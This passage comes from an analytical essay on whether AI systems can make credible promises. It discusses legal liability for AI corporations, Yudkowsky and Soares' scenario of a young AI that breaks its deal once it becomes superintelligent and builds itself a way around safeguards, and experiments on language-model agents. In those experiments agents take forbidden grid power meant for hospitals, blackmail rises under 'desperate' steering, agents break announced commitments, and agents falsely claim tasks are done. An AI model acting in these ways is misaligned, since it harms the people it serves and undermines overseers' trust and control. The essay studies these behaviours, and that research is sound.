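The proposal is meant to help the law work out which AI system did what. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that creates 17 copies of itself to improve a household's internet connection and brings in systems from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection. A promisee could have the same problem if the AI agent that gave her its word has since been shut down and she needs to know who, if anyone, owes her something.

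An A-corp would have to attach a secure digital certificate to everything it did. An act without the certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's. A contract with the certificate would bind the A-corp no matter which systems were running it, just as a company must still honor its bonds after its directors have left.

Arbel and colleagues expect legal penalties to work because an AI system needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve almost any goal. If an A-corp has to pay damages, the systems running it have less to spend on their goals, so they have a reason to obey the law even if they don't care about it. Arbel and colleagues call this reasoning "purely pragmatic" and say it doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious. In their view, A-corps that carelessly give control to systems with different goals will waste their resources and eventually fail.

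A simple example shows how such a penalty could make a promise credible. Suppose an A-corp could gain $40,000 by breaking a contract, which would cost its customer $100,000. If she has an even chance of recovering her loss in court, the A-corp can expect to pay $50,000 on average, so it does better to perform. But suppose it would have only $60,000 for her to seize, counting the money it gained by breaking the contract. Its expected loss is then $30,000, and breaking the contract pays. In general, if money is all that counts, the A-corp performs when

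chance of losing in court × (damages or available assets, whichever is less) > gain from breaking the contract.

The customer should therefore check what the A-corp owns, or ask for a deposit. She should also ask what it wants the money for. A penalty means less to an A-corp that has nearly finished its only project, because it has little further use for computing power.

Locking up a robot would be only for show, but seizing an A-corp's assets would limit what it could do and get the customer her money. Véliz could reply, perhaps rightly, that this is deterrence and not punishment, because nothing in the A-corp values what it has lost, but the customer would have a claim to compensation either way. People wouldn't necessarily escape blame either, because every A-corp would have identifiable human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. These owners would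 presumably mind losing money, so feeling wouldn't be entirely absent, but they needn't take part in the decision to keep a promise.

Being answerable in court doesn't make an A-corp committed to its word. An A-corp with ample assets that follows the rule above will break its contract once the chance of losing in court drops below 40%. It is reoptimizing, so to rely on it where no court could help her, the customer would have to find out how the AI systems running it make their decisions.

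## Could an AI system that does not suffer be a credible promiser?

Suppose B is an AI system that feels nothing, although it is unsettled whether any present system has feelings. If the functionalist reading is right, B's lack of feeling shouldn't matter much to A, who still needs to know how likely B is to keep its word when it would gain by breaking it. Some researchers expect that a sufficiently powerful AI system would break its word, which raises the question of whether their reasons have anything to do with a lack of feeling.

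### A deal with a young AI

Yudkowsky and Soares, under whose decision theory the hitchhiker should pay, don't expect AI systems to keep their promises to people. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), they imagine a young AI that people could still shut down and that doesn't care what happens to them. People consider letting it grow into a superintelligence in exchange for its promise to spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future they would find wonderful.

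Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't make this deal, partly because the AI probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake. People often do, even when the other side can do nothing more for them, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain as an evolutionary shortcut. A reputation for honesty brings benefits only in the distant future, and natural selection could more easily give people a general distaste for lying and cheating than make them honest only when their reputation was at stake. An AI could get the useful results of honour another way, without the feelings that keep people honest when honesty is no longer useful.

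AI developers train their systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to improve its results. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent would happen to find the same shortcut as evolution. They expect that even training an AI on examples of kept deals would give it some strange preference that is loosely related to keeping deals, much as a taste for ice cream is loosely related to leaving descendants.

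The AI wouldn't have a practical reason to pay either. Once it became superintelligent, nobody could punish it, and anything it gave to people would leave it with less for its own goals. It would be like the hitchhiker at the cash machine, but with much more money at stake.

Finally, people couldn't check the AI's promise. It might offer them tools for analysing its inner workings, but they couldn't tell whether the tools were sound. It might help them build safeguards, but an AI clever enough to build good ones could also leave itself a way around them. Even if it were sincere, it might be wrong about what it would do once it was more intelligent.

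### Would it help if the AI could suffer?

Yudkowsky and Soares's worry doesn't depend on the AI's lack of feeling. An AI could suffer whenever it failed to reach its goals and still not mind breaking its word. Even if it had something like human honour, they would still be worried, because people who feel guilt also break promises when they become powerful enough. European colonists made treaties with Native American tribes and broke some of them once the tribes could no longer resist. Other rulers rewarded even their foreign supporters generously, so honour sometimes survives a change in power, but few people would risk everything on it.

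Guilt would make the superintelligence give up the resources only if feeling guilty was worse for it than losing them, and a system that can rewrite itself could remove the guilt, like the traveller who can take a free pill at the city limits. People can also alter or copy an AI system, so the system that has to keep the promise may not have the dispositions of the one that made it.

Suffering would not make an AI's promise easier to check, because people would still have to find out whether guilt would control what the AI did.

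### How far the argument reaches

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI systems may keep deals, especially if their developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. They doubt a system would keep doing so as it became much more capable. They suggest treating the later system as a different person, and cautiously compare it to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises he made when he was four.

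Comparing the AI to a four-year-old isn't entirely fair. A four-year-old's promises don't bind him later because he didn't understand them, but someone who makes a promise at 20 is still bound by it at 40, however much wiser he has become. An AI that can negotiate over the future of the universe seems more like the 20-year-old. But this affects only whether the superintelligence would be obliged to keep its promise, and people need to know whether it would.

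A better reply challenges the claim about training. Evolution did not involve copying examples of honourable behaviour, but developers first train language models to predict human writing, and predicting what an honest character will do is hard without representing something about honesty. Such a model may therefore be more likely to acquire a human-like regard for promises than an AI that learned from nothing human. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this regard a mask that is likely to fail in a superintelligence. Neither side can settle the point, because nobody has a superintelligence to test.

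The reply also applies to the claim that the AI has no practical reason to pay, because someone who is committed in Sen's sense keeps his word without a further reason. If training could produce a lasting commitment of this kind, the superintelligence would pay even though nobody could force it to.

People arguably don't need proof that an AI is honest. In an example on the website, a working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should buy the car if the chance that it works is above 80%. If her alternative were terrible, she could accept a much lower chance. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a case, in which a reckless developer is two months from building another superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the young AI. A small chance that the young AI is honest might then seem worth taking.

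They answer that the AI can follow this reasoning too. If people are desperate enough to release it whether or not it would keep its word, it gains nothing by being an AI that would. This corresponds to the case in the trust game where A trusts keepers and breakers equally often, so a functional decision theorist would cheat. Desperation makes it more reasonable for people to accept the deal, but it also removes one of the AI's reasons to honour it, so only an AI that cared about its word anyway would still keep it.

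Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligences could make deals with each other because they could read each other's minds, roughly as FairBots read code. Two superintelligences could also build a third AI that both trusted and gradually hand over power to it, much as Schelling's two donors split their payments to the Red Cross. People can't yet read an AI's mind well enough to take part in such deals.

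This is a strong case against relying on an AI's promise to share the universe, since nobody could enforce the promise or test the AI with a comparable temptation beforehand. It applies much less to an AI that promises to deliver a report on Friday.

### Guilt as a line of text

For smaller promises, a designer could try to give an AI system a functional cost. *(How) Can robots make commitments?* (Michael and Salice, 2014) discusses robots that would make commitments, be motivated to honour them, and expect others to be motivated too. A robot that expects people to keep their side of a bargain can notice when they don't, so it need not be easy to exploit.

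In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave language models a simple form of guilt. They placed four copies of the same model in a 13-turn simulated survival game. Each agent uses one unit of power per turn and shuts down for good if it runs out. Agents can draw on a shared battery or give power to each other. They can also take 10 units at a time from a city grid, but the instructions forbid this and warn that the grid supplies hospitals and homes.

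When power is scarce, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5 to survive. The battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each takes 2.5. When power is plentiful, each starts with 30 and needs nothing more.

The "guilt" is a number that rises by 10 when an agent uses the grid and falls by 1 each turn. While the number is above a threshold, for about three turns, the program adds a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that the agent feels guilty and has an impulse to put things right. A second number rises when an agent shares power or joins the others at a discussion table, and triggers a message about satisfaction. Mohammadi and Yavari tested this system on two of the worst offenders among 11 models and compared it with a fixed instruction that described the same feelings from the start. The table shows how many times the four agents together used the forbidden grid, averaged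 over ten runs.

| Version | Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce power | Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce power | Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful power | Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 36.0 | 31.3 | 24.7 | 19.7 |
| Fixed instruction | 8.5 | 20.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Satisfaction messages only | 33.1 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 4.3 |
| Guilt messages only | 8.8 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| Both kinds of message | 8.2 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
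| Both, with a memory of past offences | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

The guilt messages greatly reduced the offences, and we don't need to suppose that the models felt anything to explain this. But Mohammadi and Yavari overstate the messages' advantage over a fixed instruction. Without the added memory, the messages clearly beat the instruction only for Qwen when power was scarce. When power was plentiful, the instruction did at least as well.

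The messages also come too late to prevent a first offence. With memory, Qwen's four agents used the grid 3.9 times between them when power was scarce, or about once each. They resembled the reformers in Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulations, who defect once and then stop. Reform after one offence is useful to someone who will deal with B repeatedly, but A has only one chance and would lose everything she had staked if B offended even once.

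An agent that knew about the guilt before acting could take it into account, as a person does. Some agents with the fixed instruction did so, but not in the way a promisee would want. They planned to use the grid and then make up for it by giving power to another agent. Mohammadi and Yavari call this "transactional morality", and one would expect it of an agent that treats guilt as an acceptable consequence of an act rather than a reason not to do it.

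Even the agents that tried to make amends often made them to the wrong people. They apologised to each other and shared their power with each other, although the victims were the people in the hospitals and homes. The simulation gave them no way to return power to the grid, so they could hardly have done better, but a promisee needs amends to be made to her.

The results concern obedience to a rule, because no agent in the game was deciding whether to keep a promise in return for something a partner had done. The most encouraging result for A may come from a model that had no guilt mechanism. When power was scarce, the four Claude 3.5 Haiku agents used the grid only 0.1 times per run on average, even when using it would have kept them running, and fewer than half of them survived. This looks more like a reliable disposition than anything the guilt messages produced in the other two models.

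### Emotion-like states inside a model

The guilt in that experiment came from outside the model, as text. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have looked for something similar inside a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). They had it write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a "vector", a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

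The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, the researchers checked a "guilty" vector with a message that didn't mention guilt, from a user who had gone to a party and forgotten their mother's birthday.

The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. They had it choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to rate each activity, much as chess players are rated from their results. They then added a vector to the model's internal activity while it read about some of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" one lowered them by 303. For comparison, being trusted with something important, which the model strongly favoured, had a rating of 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people had 583.

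Sofroniew and colleagues call these internal states functional emotions and say they don't imply subjective experience. They are close to what a functional cost would need to be, because they change choices and researchers can identify them without knowing whether the model feels them. Researchers could test this directly for promises by turning the "guilty" vector up or down while a model decides whether to keep its word.

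Such states could also make a promiser less reliable. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers turned up the "desperate" vector, the model's rate of blackmail rose from 22% to 72%, while turning up "calm" reduced it to zero. A desperate person may likewise break a promise he would normally keep. So even if A knew that B had something like guilt, she would also need to know what other states might overpower it.

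The small-model study found emotion representations in nine models from five families. Steering these representations changed behaviour even in a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If such states showed that a system could suffer, very simple systems would count as sufferers too. It is more plausible that these states can influence a system's behaviour without the system suffering, though these experiments can't prove that they do.

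A person who promised something last year may feel a pang when the day comes, even if he hasn't thought about it since. A model may have nothing to respond to if its current text contains no trace of the promise. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters to the passage the model is processing, and they found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. The model can still recover what it needs from earlier in the conversation, but its designers would have to give it a record of its other promises and make sure it checks that record.

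### When a model says sorry

A promisee will usually see a model's messages but not its internal activity. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's apologies predict what it does next. They ran 8,640 games in which two copies of the same model faced a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters told the copies how the previous round had gone. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had written, and chose whether to cooperate.

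The table shows how often the apologising or non-apologising copy cooperated after a round in which both had defected.

| Model | If it apologised | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | Too few cases |
| Mistral Large 3 | 49% | 94% |

An apology from Claude suggested that it would cooperate next, whereas one from Mistral suggested that it would defect. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting and almost always cooperated afterwards, so a partner could rely on them but would learn little from the apology. Mistral also apologised when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In the 30 games where this happened and the copies knew nothing about earlier rounds, both copies apologised and then defected.

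The models' stated reasons didn't reliably predict their behavior either. When a copy had defected against a cooperative partner and said it wanted to repair trust, both copies cooperated in the next round about 74% of the time for Claude and 23% for Mistral. Once, a Claude agent proposed that both should cooperate and then defected. Ufeoshi and colleagues don't treat this as proof of deception, because the agents sometimes confused the two options. For example, another Claude agent recommended mutual defection and called it cooperation.

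In a second experiment, a model could back up its apology by taking on some of the other copy's penalty points. According to Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, such a cost should help separate honest apologies from fake ones. After a round in which it alone had defected, GPT-5.5 took on points in 29 of 30 games and cooperated afterwards every time. Mistral took them on in all 30 but then cooperated in only 18. Claude took them on in 14 and cooperated in five of those.

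This is weak evidence against costly apologies in general. The points had no use outside the game, and the experiment ended after one more choice, although the instructions described a repeated game. By contrast, an A-corp that paid its customer from money it needed for computing would give up something that mattered to its plans.

People's remorse was a doubtful guide in Schniter and Sheremeta's experiment, and A has even less reason to assume that a machine's apology means what her own would. She has to learn what an apology predicts for each model, and perhaps learn it again when the developer releases a new version.

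### What present systems do with their promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models in six games. In one, players decide how many fish to take from a lake that collapses if they take too many. In another, at least one player must volunteer to accept a loss, or all of them lose heavily. In every game, players announce what they will do and then choose in private. The models' choices differed from their announcements in 56.6% of the scenarios. In games with only two options, when models could gain by departing from their announcements, they did so more than 70% of the time.

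The first figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts some broken promises that hurt nobody. If too many players have announced that they will go to a small bar, one of them may leave everyone better off by staying at home. The experimenters also assigned the announcements, instead of letting the models choose them, so that every model would face the same opportunities.

Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks a commitment someone else assigned to it would probably break its own as well. That doesn't follow, because Vanberg's subjects kept their own promises more often than they honoured somebody else's. Language models might show a similar difference, but only an experiment in which they make their own promises could show whether they do.

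Another model judged the written reasoning behind 20,428 choices that broke an announcement, and in most cases it found no sign that the player was aware of breaking it. Written reasoning may leave out things that affected the choice, but many of the models seem to have just picked whichever action looked best at the time, without weighing their announcement against the gain. A penalty for breaking promises, felt or unfelt, can't influence a choice unless something in the agent registers that the choice would break one.

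Other promises fail even though the promiser isn't tempted to break them. A chatbot may say "I will remind you tomorrow" although it won't run again until the user writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) calls this an empty commitment, because nothing in the system can carry it out. Other examples are an offer to email a summary without access to email, and an assurance that a colleague will call when the system can't contact one.

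In one test, models received 293 requests for things such as reminders, callbacks and messages to send later. Four fairly small, freely downloadable models failed in 45.9% of their replies when they had no tools and no information about their own limits. A failure could be an empty promise or a false claim that the job was already done. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4%. That figure needs some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol also graded the replies, including its own.

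These rates don't describe ordinary conversations. Tang and colleagues chose requests that invite this sort of promise, wrote about half of them from templates, and found almost no such requests in public records of people talking to chatbots. People may make more of them as developers give AI systems calendars, memories and the ability to act on their own. But even when they had the right tool, all the models sometimes made a promise and then didn't use the tool to keep it.

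Guilt would not have helped B keep any of these promises, because a chatbot that isn't running tomorrow can't remind anyone. A needs B to have an accurate idea of what it can do here, and a tendency not to promise more. Worry about letting people down may produce that tendency in a conscientious person, but Tang and colleagues got some of the same benefit from much simpler measures. Telling the small models what they could and couldn't do nearly halved their failures when they had no way to carry out the requests, but made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. A separate program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite doubtful ones worked better. It also led to fewer refusals of requests the model could have fulfilled than a strict instruction to use the tool or say no.

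The two studies suggest that a system that promises things it can't do needs a check on its abilities when it makes a promise, while one that ignores its announcements needs a check that it follows them when it acts. Neither study shows that a system without feelings can't be reliable, but neither would give A much reason to trust an untested model's promise when the model could gain by breaking it.

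### How people treat a machine's word

People may not trust a machine even if it is reliable. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to artificial partners. People often apply social rules such as politeness and returning favours to computers, even when they know they are dealing with a computer. A humanlike design can also increase their trust, which is a risk if the design is unrelated to how the system behaves.

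Knowing that a partner is a machine can instead make people cooperate less. The review describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a program. The experimenters didn't always tell them the truth about which it was. The programs were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when the partners knew they were playing with a program. Nobody was relying on a promise in this game, and the experiment predates today's chatbots, but it suggests that people could trust a machine less than its behaviour deserves.

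Yasseri and colleagues also suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. That would be a problem for any bargain in which the machine performs first. In 2024, some users found that ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if they promised it $2,000, which they didn't intend to pay. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares object to such false promises, although they think ChatGPT probably isn't conscious. They ask how people would feel if aliens broke a deal with them because humans lacked some quality that only the aliens cared about.
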